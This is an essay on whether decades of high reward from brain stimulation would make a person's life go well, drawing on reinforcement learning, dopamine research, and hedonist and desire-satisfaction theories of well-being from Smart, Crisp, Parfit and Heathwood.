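# Whether a life of high reward produced by direct brain stimulation would be good for the person

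## The question and the ideas it depends on

Humans and other animals learn partly from brain signals that mark some events as good and others as bad. Food, warmth and company normally set off the favourable signals. An electrode in the right place can set them off without these things, and an animal will work to get the current again. Researchers call this effect brain stimulation reward. If an implant kept a person's reward signals high for decades, would that person have a good life? The answer depends partly on what makes any life good for the person living it, and partly on facts about brains, such as what the signals do and whether raising them feels like anything.

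Two imagined lives give the question something definite to work on.

In the stimulated life, a surgeon implants an electrode in a woman of twenty-five, and the current keeps her reward signals high until she dies at eighty-five. Nurses feed and wash her, turn her to prevent bedsores, and treat her when she falls ill. The implant never fails, the tissue around the wire stays healthy, and the effect does not wear off. She has no job and learns little. Her friends visit only at first. She knows where she is and nobody has deceived her, unlike people in the philosopher Robert Nozick's better-known experience machine, an imagined device that gives them a convincing but false life.

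In the ordinary life the same woman never has the operation, and she also dies at eighty-five. She trains as a physiotherapist, marries, divorces, keeps three close friends for forty years, and in middle age learns enough Portuguese to read novels in it. She likes her food. Her knees hurt from sixty onwards, and she spends most of a year grieving for her brother. It is a fairly good life, and its rewards come from meals, company, work and learning.

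The case assumes that the person has nurses and a reliable implant. An actual person absorbed in stimulation might stop eating, and everyone would agree that starving was bad for her. The assumptions rule out such harms, leaving only the high reward itself and whatever it displaces to be judged. The description leaves open whether she enjoys the stimulation. "Reward" is a term from learning theory, where it has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, so high reward does not necessarily mean enjoyment.

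### Reward, value and the rule that connects them

Reinforcement learning is the theory of learning by trial and error. Computer scientists use it to train machines and neuroscientists use it to model animals; Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the usual textbook. The theory separates an agent, which learns and acts, from an environment, which is everything the agent deals with. At each moment the environment is in some state. The agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward signal. Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) calls the source of that number the "critic". The reward function is the rule by which the critic assigns numbers to states.

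An agent that went only by the next number would do badly, since good things often take several steps to reach. So most agents of this kind also learn to estimate value, meaning the total reward to expect from a state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the expected amount, r₀ is the reward on the next step, r₁ is the reward on the step after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reward and value can differ widely. For someone starting a holiday, an airport queue at five in the morning brings little reward but has high value.

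The agent has to learn these values from experience. One method, temporal-difference learning, revises the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent has just moved from state s to state s′ and received reward r. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is r plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single error moves the estimate.

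De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, α is 0.5, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that no reward follows the cheese, so V(s′) is 0. At first, the mouse expects no reward from the sound.

| Trial | Value of the sound before | Reward | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
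|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

After ten trials, the value of the sound is almost 1 and the error is close to 0. The cheese still gives a reward of 1, but the mouse has nothing more to learn from it. If the cheese then fails to arrive, the reward is 0, the error is about −1, and the value of the sound drops by half.

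Suppose next a light starts to come on just before the sound. No cheese arrives between the light and the sound, so the reward on that step is 0. But the sound already has a value of 1, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The value of the light rises to 0.45 after one trial and approaches 0.9 with repetition. The mouse learns to value the light because it had already learned to value the sound. Psychologists call the sound and the light secondary reinforcers, and money is the obvious human example.

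Recordings from the brain fit this rule well. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a light came on. The experimenters recorded single neurons that release dopamine. Early in training, most of these cells fired in a burst just after the juice arrived. Some days later, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice failed to come, their firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. The juice was the same throughout, so their firing reflected the prediction error, not the reward.

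Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank this among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also note that many dopamine cells behave differently, and that in one region dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simple rule does not predict. It seems safest to treat the rule as a good model of one part of how brains learn.

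### What it is for a person to have a reward function

In a video game, a programmer writes the reward function, and the learning system receives the score as a number. Juechems and Summerfield (2019) point out in *Where does value come from?* that an animal instead receives sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. Their worth varies with the animal's condition, so the same hamburger is worth less to a person who is nervous about an exam.

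If the brain generates the number, then the "agent" of the theory cannot be the whole animal. Barto takes the agent to be the component that does the reward-based learning, and places the critic in the animal's own nervous system. He therefore distinguishes rewards, such as apples, from reward signals, which the brain's reward system produces. An electrode can produce the signal without the apple, and the stimulated life depends on this. Theorists dispute whether a life full of such signals is a life of high reward, and some doubt that the theory fits people at all.

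People value things in more than one way. The philosopher Patrick Butlin notes in *AI alignment and human reward* (2021) that people have various kinds of desires and preferences, and that if they learn by reinforcement, they also have reward functions. Butlin takes a person's reward function to be an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having certain values for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact have positive values in a normal human reward function, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships are not in it, because people must learn to value them. A baby may be disposed from birth to respond to friendly company, but whether she grows fond of a particular girl at her swimming club depends on her experiences.

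The word "innate" matters in this definition because learned values can lead to further learned values, as in the example of the light and the sound. Without that restriction, everything a person had ever come to like would count as part of the reward function. The definition covers only the starting point from which a person's other values develop, and two people with much the same starting point can end up caring about very different things.

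The base may extend beyond things like food and injury. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, count exploration, play and discovery as primary rewards, built in by evolution, because animals pursue them without first learning to associate them with food or any other bodily need. If that is right, a person's curiosity is innate, even though her taste for a particular book is learned.

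An experiment in the same paper bears on how far a reward function should be trusted as a guide to what is good. Singh and colleagues put a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's "fitness", their stand-in for reproductive success, rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They then compared 3,240 reward functions by the fitness each produced over a lifetime of learning. Functions based only on hunger produced lower fitness than some that also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and functions that made relief from thirst too rewarding produced agents that were seldom thirsty but had low fitness.

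A reward function can serve its purpose well while rewarding something that isn't itself part of success. In humans, that purpose was to help our ancestors reproduce. What is good for a person may overlap heavily with what helped them reproduce, plausibly including food and company, but the theory of learning doesn't imply that the two are the same.

### What "good for the person" means

Theorists define a reward signal by what it does in learning, whereas pleasure is a matter of how an experience feels. A program that learns backgammon receives reward signals, and we can explain how it improves without supposing that it enjoys winning. In people the two may be closely connected, but Butlin treats the connection as uncertain, since pleasure might be reward itself, a reward signal, or just one kind of reward. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to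 receive electrical brain stimulation, but because of this uncertainty, the finding alone does not show whether the stimulation feels good.

The other half of the question concerns well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains as what is ultimately good *for* a person, as opposed to good in some other way. In its example, a gift to charity may be morally good and good for those who receive the money, but it is still an open question whether giving it was good for the donor. The stimulated woman might be neglecting her elderly parents, and her nurses could be looking after somebody else. These are serious complaints, but they do not show that her life is bad for her. In the ordinary life, her patients' recovered shoulders matter here only to the extent that helping those patients makes her own life better.

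Choosing the implant also wouldn't settle whether the life is good for her, because she might have misunderstood the leaflet or agreed to please her husband. Someone who concludes that the stimulated life would be bad for her need not want to forbid it, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications.

The word "good" is also ambiguous. A life can be well worth living and still be much worse than another life the same person could have had. Someone might think that the stimulated woman is better off than if she had never existed, but that she lost a great deal by having the operation. The comparison with the ordinary life is meant to show that loss, if there is one.

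Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that Parfit (1984) sets out in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. According to hedonism, only pleasure makes a life good for the person, and only displeasure makes it bad. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life is good for someone to the extent that what they want happens. According to objective list theories, several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. None of these theories is stated in terms of reward signals, so judging the implant by any of them requires some further fact, such as how the current feels or what the woman wants.

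The question also matters in practice. Surgeons already implant electrodes in the brains of patients with Parkinson's disease and other conditions, and many patients live with them for years. The question also bears on some researchers' proposal that AI systems should learn what people value and promote it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that most work on this proposal tries to learn people's preferences, and argues against doing so. AI systems could instead learn human reward functions, but Butlin gives the possibility of a high-reward life produced by brain stimulation as one reason for pessimism about this approach. Any candidate can be tested in the same way, by asking whether a life that scored highly on the measure an AI system was promoting would be good for the person living it.

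## The view that it would be good because pleasure is what counts

Hedonism gives the stimulated life its best chance of coming out ahead. Hedonists don't need to find the woman with the implant some substitute for friendship or knowledge, because on their theory she only ever needed those things for the pleasure they brought. Their argument is short:

1. A life is good for the person to the extent that it contains pleasure, and bad for her to the extent that it contains displeasure. Nothing else counts in itself.
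2. The stimulation gives the woman intense and almost unbroken pleasure for sixty years.
3. The stimulated life therefore contains more pleasure and less displeasure than the ordinary life.
4. So the stimulated life is better for her.

Premise 2 is a factual claim about brains, and it may be false. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, doubt that the classic "pleasure electrodes" produce pleasure at all. If Premise 2 is true, whether the argument succeeds depends on Premise 1.

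Hedonists use "pleasure" broadly. Chris Heathwood's encyclopedia entry *Hedonism* lists falling in love, helping a friend and reading a novel alongside chocolate and sex, so the ordinary life contains plenty of it. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. To use invented figures, if the ordinary life averages 2 on a scale from −10 to 10, including the divorce, the bad knees and the year of grief, and the implant holds the woman at 7, then over sixty years the ordinary life scores 120 and the stimulated life 420. On Bentham's measure, only more pleasure or less pain could make up the difference.

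### Why hedonists think nothing is missing

The obvious objection is that she has lost her friends, her work and her Portuguese. Hedonists count these as losses only if they reduce her pleasure. In support of this view, the philosopher Roger Crisp's workshop paper *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) describes a woman called R who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it. Crisp doubts that such a life has any value for R. If he is right, these things are good for a person only because she enjoys them.

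The example proves less than that. A rough analogy from J. J. C. Smart's first half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973) helps to show why. Smart compares the value of an experience, as John Stuart Mill saw it, to the product x × y × z, where x is its pleasantness and the other letters stand for its other qualities. R's life scores zero because its x is zero, but an intensely pleasant life with a y of zero would also score zero. Someone can therefore agree with Crisp about R and still reject the stimulated life. Crisp objects that if appreciating a novel adds value when we enjoy it, it should be able to add value without enjoyment too. It isn't clear why, since a factor in a product can matter a great deal and still add nothing when another factor is zero.

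Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues more directly, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, that pleasure is good in itself because of how it feels, "regardless of how it may have come about". On this view, if a torturer's pleasure feels as good as that of someone nursing an injured bird, the two pleasures are equally good in themselves, however terrible the torturer's character may be for everyone else. By the same reasoning, pleasure from an electrical current is as good in itself as pleasure from a friend's arrival, if the two feel equally good.

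Rawlette claims that "good in itself" just means having this felt quality. She supports this by pointing out how odd it would be to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way. That does sound odd, which is a reason to count pleasure as a good. But "friendship is also good in itself" doesn't sound odd. Someone who says it may be wrong, as hedonism requires, but she doesn't seem to have misunderstood the word "good".

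### Smart's electrode operator

Smart's essay, a revision of one he published in 1961, discusses a life much like the stimulated one. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare. He wanted to know whether utilitarians who disagree about pleasure would also disagree about what to do.

J. J. C. Smart argued that hedonists and people who think some pleasures are better in themselves will usually agree in practice about which to encourage. Bentham had held that pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. But people tire of pushpin, Smart thought, whereas the pleasure of poetry tends to lead to further pleasures, for the reader and for others. Bentham called pleasures that lead to others "fecund". A hedonist schoolmaster can therefore encourage poetry without thinking it better in itself.

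Olds and Milner's experiments on rats made Smart less sure that this agreement would last. He imagines a bald man of the future with electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating and one for drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time at the switch that controls them. Smart asks whether all our ethical planning should lead to this and answers, "Surely not." He adds that we want to say men were made for higher things, even though we know that evolution didn't make them *for* anything.

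A hedonist might object to the man's life because his pleasures do not lead to further pleasures. Overeating, for example, leaves people unhealthy and listless. Smart doubts that electrical stimulation is comparable, since the current would bypass the body's usual chemistry and might not dull later pleasures. He worries more that if everybody became an electrode operator, people might lose interest in everything else and the human race might die out.

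So Smart changes the facts of the case. The operator now does his full share of work, spends a few contented hours at the switch each evening, and suffers no after-effects. His pleasure is so great, and so easy to repeat, that it no longer matters whether it leads to other pleasures. Smart also supposes that medicine, farming and engineering might improve until most people could spend most of their time this way without going hungry or falling ill. He thinks the pure hedonist would have to call this the ideal society. In the stimulated life, the nurses and the reliable implant remove the same practical drawbacks, so the pure hedonist has to approve of that life as well.

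Smart was not a pure hedonist. He reasons that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, then a contented fish is as good as the sheep and a contented beetle as good as the fish, which he finds hard to accept. He has no doubt that the operator is contented and enjoying himself, but he finds it harder to say whether the operator is *happy*, because "happy" is partly evaluative. Smart thinks that when we call people happy, we describe their contentment and enjoyment, but we also express contentment at the prospect of their being in that state and of being in it ourselves.

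We are usually pleased at the prospect of a state we would be content in. The electrodes are an exception, because we would be content once wired up but displeased to hear today that it starts tomorrow. Smart contrasts this with the reverse case, a cable car ride he once took up a mountain. He bought the ticket knowing that he would soon wish he hadn't, and he would have been annoyed if the clerk had refused to sell it to him.

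On this account, the woman might refuse to call the stimulated life happy when she hears of the plan at twenty-four, and gladly call it happy at twenty-six. Smart doesn't think any further fact shows which answer is correct. He thinks ultimate ethical principles express attitudes, so two utilitarians could know everything about the operator and still disagree. This explains our hesitation well, but anyone who thinks there is a truth about what is good for her, and wants to know which of her two opinions to believe, will be disappointed.

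### Morillo's reward event theory

Carolyn Morillo, a philosopher at the University of New Orleans, drew on facts about the brain to develop what she called a reward event theory, in articles of 1990 and 1992 and a book, *Contingent Creatures* (1995). People pursue things that have little in common, such as soup, applause and the last clue of a crossword. On Morillo's theory, the thing they value for its own sake is always an event in the brain's reward system, which they experience as pleasure. She holds that pleasure is a distinct quality of experience, separable from any thought or belief, that it is essential to all positive motivation, and that, morality aside, it is the only thing good in itself.

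If that is right, the electrode doesn't supply a counterfeit. It produces the very thing the soup was for, by a shorter route.

The theory relies on evidence about motivation, but what motivates people can differ from what they value. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) distinguishes the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure from the claim that pleasure sustains their desires. A man may want world peace all his life and never see it. Perhaps he would stop wanting it if the thought of it gave him no pleasure, but peace is still what he wants. Similarly, the reward system might explain why the woman in the ordinary life keeps caring about her friends without showing that she cares about them for the sake of the reward. *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together* (Schroeder, 2014) goes further and rejects the claim that people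 ultimately seek only pleasure.

Even if pleasure were all that people ultimately wanted, concluding that it is their only good would require the further premise that only what people want for its own sake is good for them. Heathwood points out that this premise is itself a desire-satisfaction theory. Pleasure would then be good because people want it, and hedonism would not be the basic truth about well-being.

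A hedonist also has to decide whether the value lies in the event in the brain or in the feeling. According to the philosopher Peter Carruthers in *Pleasure and Desire*, the event can occur without the feeling, because some pleasure is unconscious, such as the reward signals that the brain receives from the gut after a person eats sugar or fat. It is hard to see how an event that the woman with the implant never feels could benefit her. A hedonist therefore does better to place the value in the feeling, but then evidence that an electrode drives the reward system is not yet evidence that it does her any good.

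Carruthers also thinks that pleasures carry information about what is adaptive, and so can be correct or incorrect. By that standard, the implant produces sixty years of incorrect pleasure. A hedonist can reply that the pleasure feels no worse for being incorrect.

### Engineered pleasure as something to work towards

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng wants scientists to invent a brain stimulation device that everyone can use, and he expects it to reduce depression, crime and the use of hard drugs. In *Happiness studies*, Ng (2008) names brain stimulation and genetic engineering as possible breakthroughs in overcoming the biological limits on happiness. On a podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world* (2018), he argues that most pleasures fade with repetition because this kept our ancestors from eating too much. Since nothing stimulated their brains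 directly, no such limit evolved for that pleasure, and it should stay intense.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because a mechanism that evolved to limit the pleasure of food might act at a later stage than the one the electrode stimulates, and so limit the electrode's effects too. Only experiments can show whether it does.

Ng's device sounds like something people would use while otherwise living as usual, as Smart's operator does after work. That is easier to welcome than the stimulated life, since a person could use the device for an hour a day without losing her friends. But Ng also holds that only happiness is valuable in itself. If so, the only reasons to stop after an hour are practical, such as having a job to do, and in the stimulated life the nurses and the implant have removed most of those reasons.

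David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, prefers genetic changes to direct brain stimulation. The changes he hopes for would raise the level around which people's moods vary, so that people would still enjoy some experiences more than others and would go on exploring, thinking and loving one another. In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". He complains that talk of engineered happiness makes people think of a rat pressing a lever, a condition he calls wireheading, or of soma, the drug that keeps everyone docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

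For the woman in the example, this would mean a third life, in which she trains as a physiotherapist, keeps her friends, learns Portuguese and feels much better throughout. That life could be good on almost any theory of well-being, so its appeal does little to show that the life with the electrode would be good for her.

Pearce asserts that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes boring. If he is right, a pure hedonist can prefer the richer life only when it contains more pleasure or has better effects. Anyone who would choose the richer life for the woman's own sake when both lives contain equal pleasure thinks that something besides the amount of pleasure matters.

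### Haydn and the oyster

A famous example tests whether the amount of pleasure could be all that matters. Crisp published it in 1997, and BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces it. In it, you are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice of two. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who writes wonderful music, succeeds, travels and enjoys himself. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild sensual pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you choose Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, the angel offers to let the oyster live as long as you like.

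Suppose Haydn averages 5 on the earlier scale and the oyster 0.1. Haydn's total over 77 years is 77 × 5 = 385. The oyster's total passes that after 3,850 years and continues to grow. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had imagined a similar creature in the 1920s and, as Kraut (2024) reports, added that its life would at some point be a million times better than the best human life, which on these figures would take 3.85 billion years. McTaggart accepted this result, although he was not a hedonist.

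Non-hedonists have this problem too. Heathwood observes that any plausible theory gives sensory pleasure some value, and that with enough time this value can outweigh everything else.

The oyster is a slightly misleading comparison for the stimulated life, however. Its total exceeds Haydn's because it has very faint pleasure for thousands of years, whereas the woman with the implant has intense pleasure within a normal lifespan. A hedonist could limit how much value length alone adds to a life, and so rank Haydn's life above the oyster's, without changing the result of 420 to 120. The objection that applies to both cases is that some enjoyments seem to be worth more than others for reasons unrelated to amount.

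### Can a hedonist say no?

Mill held that some pleasures, such as those of the intellect and the imagination, are of higher quality than bodily ones. On his test, one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other. Critics reply that if the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, Mill has only restated the claim that the quantity of pleasure is what matters, and that if they are better because they are nobler, he has accepted a good other than pleasure.

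Crisp tried to find a position between the two. A woman who has just read *Pride and Prejudice* may say that no amount of cold lemonade could give her as much enjoyment, and explain this by pointing to the novel's wit and syntax. These qualities make her enjoyment as great as it is, but Crisp's hedonist insists that only the enjoyment makes her better off.

Crisp then challenged this reply by supposing that the angel also offers to alter your desires, so that you would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's, even after knowing both. Crisp says the hedonist must then "bite the bullet" and accept that the oyster's life would be better for you. The stimulated woman raises the same difficulty for Mill. She had twenty-five years of ordinary life before the operation, so she knows both kinds of pleasure. If she says she would never go back, she seems to be one of Mill's competent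 judges, unless the current has changed her judgement.

Evidence from neuroscience makes the distinction between higher and lower pleasures harder to defend. In *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, Crisp and Kringelbach (2017) compare two hypotheses. On the "bolt-on" view, the brain makes any experience pleasant by adding activity in the same shared circuits. On the other view, different pleasures depend on different circuits. Brain imaging favours the bolt-on view, since food, sex, music and the sight of loved ones produce strikingly similar activity. Crisp and Kringelbach conclude that evidence for higher and lower kinds of pleasantness is lacking, though new methods might find some. If the bolt-on view is right, an electrode might in principle supply pleasantness while someone reads Jane Austen. Someone who thinks like Mill could then approve of stimulation for that reader but still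 object to it for the woman in the example, who learns little.

Appealing to variety instead doesn't help a hedonist explain what would be wrong with sixty years of one sensation. If the person in the example finds the sameness dreary, she isn't feeling much pleasure, but the example assumes that she is. If sameness makes a life worse even for someone who never notices it, then the amount of pleasure isn't all that matters. Variety would also be easy to supply, since Smart's operator already had three electrodes.

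Some hedonists change their account of what pleasure is. The items on Heathwood's list don't obviously share a feeling, so many philosophers think an experience is a pleasure because of the person's attitude to it, such as liking it or wanting it as it happens. Crisp leaned towards this view in 2003, but the published version of the paper, *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), defends the older idea that enjoyment has a feeling of its own. The attitude view matters for premise 2 because it implies that an electrode that made the woman press a button for more, while she felt indifferent to its effects, would give her no pleasure. If she likes what she feels, though, the hedonist's argument is unaffected.

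Fred Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude towards an object, and he adjusts a pleasure's value according to that object. In one version of his view, a pleasure counts for more if what the person is pleased about is true. That helps against Nozick's experience machine, but not here, because the woman is pleased about a sensation she really has. In another version, the value depends on whether the object deserves to please the person. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo 2020) sets out a similar theory under the name "objective hedonism".

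| Kind of hedonism | What determines a pleasure's value | Is the stimulated life better than the ordinary life, if the stimulation is pleasant? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity (Bentham, Rawlette) | How much pleasure there is | Yes |
| Attitude (Crisp in 2003) | How strongly she wants the experience for how it feels | Yes, if she wants it strongly enough |
| Truth (Feldman) | Whether what pleases her is true | Yes |
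| Quality (Mill) | The kind of enjoyment as well as the amount | No, if hers is only bodily |
| Worth (Feldman, Fanciullo) | Whether what she enjoys is worth enjoying | No, if a bare sensation is worth little |

Philosophers dispute whether theories on which the stimulated life would not be good are still forms of hedonism. Fanciullo prefers a theory on which the worth of what people enjoy doesn't matter, because he thinks only such a theory is faithful to the principle that enjoyment is the good. A hedonist who denies that the stimulated life would be good has to explain why an intense sensation is less worth enjoying than a Portuguese novel, without appealing to the amount of pleasure in each.

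## The view that it depends on what the person wants

According to desire-satisfaction theorists, a Portuguese novel or an electric current is good for the woman if she wants it and gets it. They therefore don't have to explain why the novel is more worth enjoying than the current. Getting what she wants also doesn't require feeling satisfied. If she wants her friends to be loyal and they are, she has what she wants even while she is thinking about something else.

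At twenty-four, the woman wants to work as a physiotherapist, see her friends and fall in love. The stimulated life gives her almost none of this, so it is a bad life by the desires she has at that age. At twenty-six, with the implant running, she may want only more stimulation, which she gets, so by her desires at that point her life could hardly go better. Desire theorists therefore cannot judge the stimulated life until they have decided which of her desires count and how to add them up.

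### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit tests one way of adding up fulfilled desires. He imagines telling you that he will improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you ample supplies. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, though the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You will spend the rest of each day as you do now. You would mildly prefer not to be an addict, because you dislike the idea and carrying the drug around is a nuisance.

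Parfit criticizes what he calls a summative theory, which adds a positive number for each satisfied desire and a negative number for each frustrated one, with larger numbers for stronger desires. To use invented figures, suppose your desire for each injection has a strength of 8, your desire not to be addicted has a strength of 2, and each counts once a day.

| Desire | Each day with the drug | Each day without it |
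|---|---|---|
| For this morning's injection | +8 | none |
| Not to be an addict | −2 | +2 |
| Summative total | +6 | +2 |
| Global total (second desire only) | −2 | +2 |

Over forty years, or 14,600 days, the summative total is 87,600 with the drug and 29,200 without it, so on this theory Parfit has greatly benefited you. He finds that implausible and thinks that having and satisfying these desires is in no way better for you.

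Parfit rejects the obvious repair to this view, which is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have, because it absurdly implies that agony isn't bad for the person in it. Someone in agony has an intense desire to be out of that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, since if she didn't mind the state it wouldn't be painful, so the repair would ignore it.

He prefers a global theory, which counts only what people want for their lives, or for parts of their lives, considered as a whole. You already considered the morning cravings when you decided that you don't want to be an addict, so the theory does not count them again. That leaves only the second desire in the table, so by this theory the drug makes your life worse.

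Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's addiction example is possible. The addict would have to want the injection badly, notice getting it and go on wanting it as it happened, all without any pleasure. Parfit holds that experiences are pleasant when the person having them wants them, so on his account the injections should be pleasant. If they are, the addict looks more like someone who craves a cup of coffee every morning and always gets one. Heathwood compares the addict's regret to the guilt that a severe religious upbringing might attach to some innocent pleasure. It would be best to lose the guilt, but someone who can't is still better off with the pleasure.

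### Counting the desires in the stimulated life

The coffee comparison doesn't apply to the implant. Parfit's drug adds a desire to a life that otherwise stays the same, whereas the implant also removes most of what the woman used to want and do, and a summative theorist has to count those losses.

Suppose that on a typical day in the ordinary life she has ten desires, each with a strength of 4, about her patients, her friends, her dinner and her knees. Seven are satisfied and three are not, so her total for the day is 28 − 12 = 16. In the stimulated life, her old desires have faded and her only desire is for the current, with a strength of 9. She always gets it, so her daily total is 9, and the ordinary life is better for her. But the theory sets no limit on how strong a desire can be. If the current makes her want it with a strength of 40, her daily total is 40 and the stimulated life is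 better for her.

The result also depends on what counts as one desire. The addict has one craving each morning, but the woman's stimulation is continuous. If her wish for it counts as a new desire every second, her total becomes enormous. Multiplying each desire's strength by its duration would avoid this, but then her wish to keep her friends would also have to count for the whole day, since it lasts just as long.

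Parfit's global theory clearly implies that becoming addicted to the drug would be bad for you, because you don't want to be an addict either before or after the first injection. The case of the woman with the implant is less clear because she may change her mind. Parfit considers a smaller change of this kind, in which he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and will be glad of whichever he chooses. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading it gives him the better evening.

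Under the global theory, if the woman would be glad of the ordinary life at a strength of 5 and the stimulated life at a strength of 9, the stimulated life is better for her. If she would spend sixty years regretting the operation, as Parfit's addict regrets the drug, the ordinary life is better. She might also stop thinking about her life as a whole and want only the next moment of stimulation. Nothing in the stimulated life would then count toward how well it goes for her, which seems wrong, because babies have no opinion of their lives as a whole, yet their lives can go well or badly for them.

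It isn't clear which of her desires are global. Heathwood points out that wanting to become a philosopher isn't a desire about one's whole life, although few desires are bigger. In contrast, "I want this current to stay on until I die" is about nearly all of the woman's remaining life. If that desire counts as global, then a craving can still determine how well her life goes, which moving from a summative to a global theory was supposed to prevent.

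### When desires change

Changes in desire are a problem for desire theories of well-being even without brain stimulation. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, defended a desire theory in 1979 but later gave it up because he saw no satisfactory way to handle such changes. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, illustrates the problem with a man who all his life has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his taste changes to easy listening. Although he wanted rock and roll for far longer, playing it would hardly do him any good. Heathwood's first solution is to count a desire only if the person gets the thing while still wanting it.

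That seems right for the party. For the stimulated life, it means that everything the woman wanted at twenty-four stops counting as soon as the current makes her stop wanting it. The loss of her old life then counts less against the implant the more of her old desires it removes.

Heathwood accepts this kind of result. In his guide to Parfit, he imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. You can never go back, but a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it, and the new life will satisfy more of your desires than the old one would have. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you. He also says he wouldn't take the offer and that refusing doesn't seem irrational, so on his view a person can reasonably turn down what is best for her. By contrast, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and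 attachments* considers a similar pill that makes a happy person abandon her career and loved ones but raises her experienced well-being over her lifetime. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she prefers to honour her present attachments.

Someone who agrees with the essay could judge both lives by the desires the woman actually has. Heathwood objects that the answer would then depend on what she chooses. If she refuses the operation, she keeps her old desires, and the stimulated life would have been worse by that standard. If she has the operation, she acquires new desires, and the stimulated life is better by those. Whichever life she chooses is therefore the better one, so the theory doesn't help her decide.

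If we count only the desires she had before the operation, we get a stable answer, which is that the stimulated life is worse for her. But this would also exclude later desires that should count. At twenty-five she had no wish to read novels in Portuguese. She developed that desire in middle age, and satisfying it is surely one of the good things in her ordinary life. A defender of the view needs a reason to count this desire but not the desire for stimulation. The obvious reason is that she acquired the first by learning about something, while an electrode produced the second. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes her well-being depend on where her desires came from as well as on whether she gets what she wants.

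Other desire theorists count only informed desires. Parfit quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's version, on which a person's good is what he would want now if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to him. This excludes a woman's desire for the implant if it depends on her having misunderstood the leaflet, but not if she understands everything and still wants the stimulation. Sidgwick went on to require that the desires be "in harmony with reason", which brings in a judgement about what is worth wanting. Heathwood also points out that giving people what they would want if they knew more may not benefit them if they don't actually want it.

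It is also hard to see how the person could become informed about the implant. A description would leave out the most important information, which is what the current feels like, so she may have to try it. But even an hour's trial might change what she wants. The theorist would then have to say whether a preference formed after the trial is informed or merely altered.

### Heathwood's reduction of pleasure to desire

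Heathwood thinks the best versions of desire theory and hedonism are the same theory, because pleasure itself consists in getting what one wants. This would connect the two views even though desire theorists and hedonists have so far seemed to be asking different questions.

Heathwood (2006), *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, adopts a version of the attitude view of pleasure for bodily sensations, such as the feel of a massage or the smell of baking bread. On this version, a sensation is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it for its own sake. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but that doesn't make the sting a pleasure.

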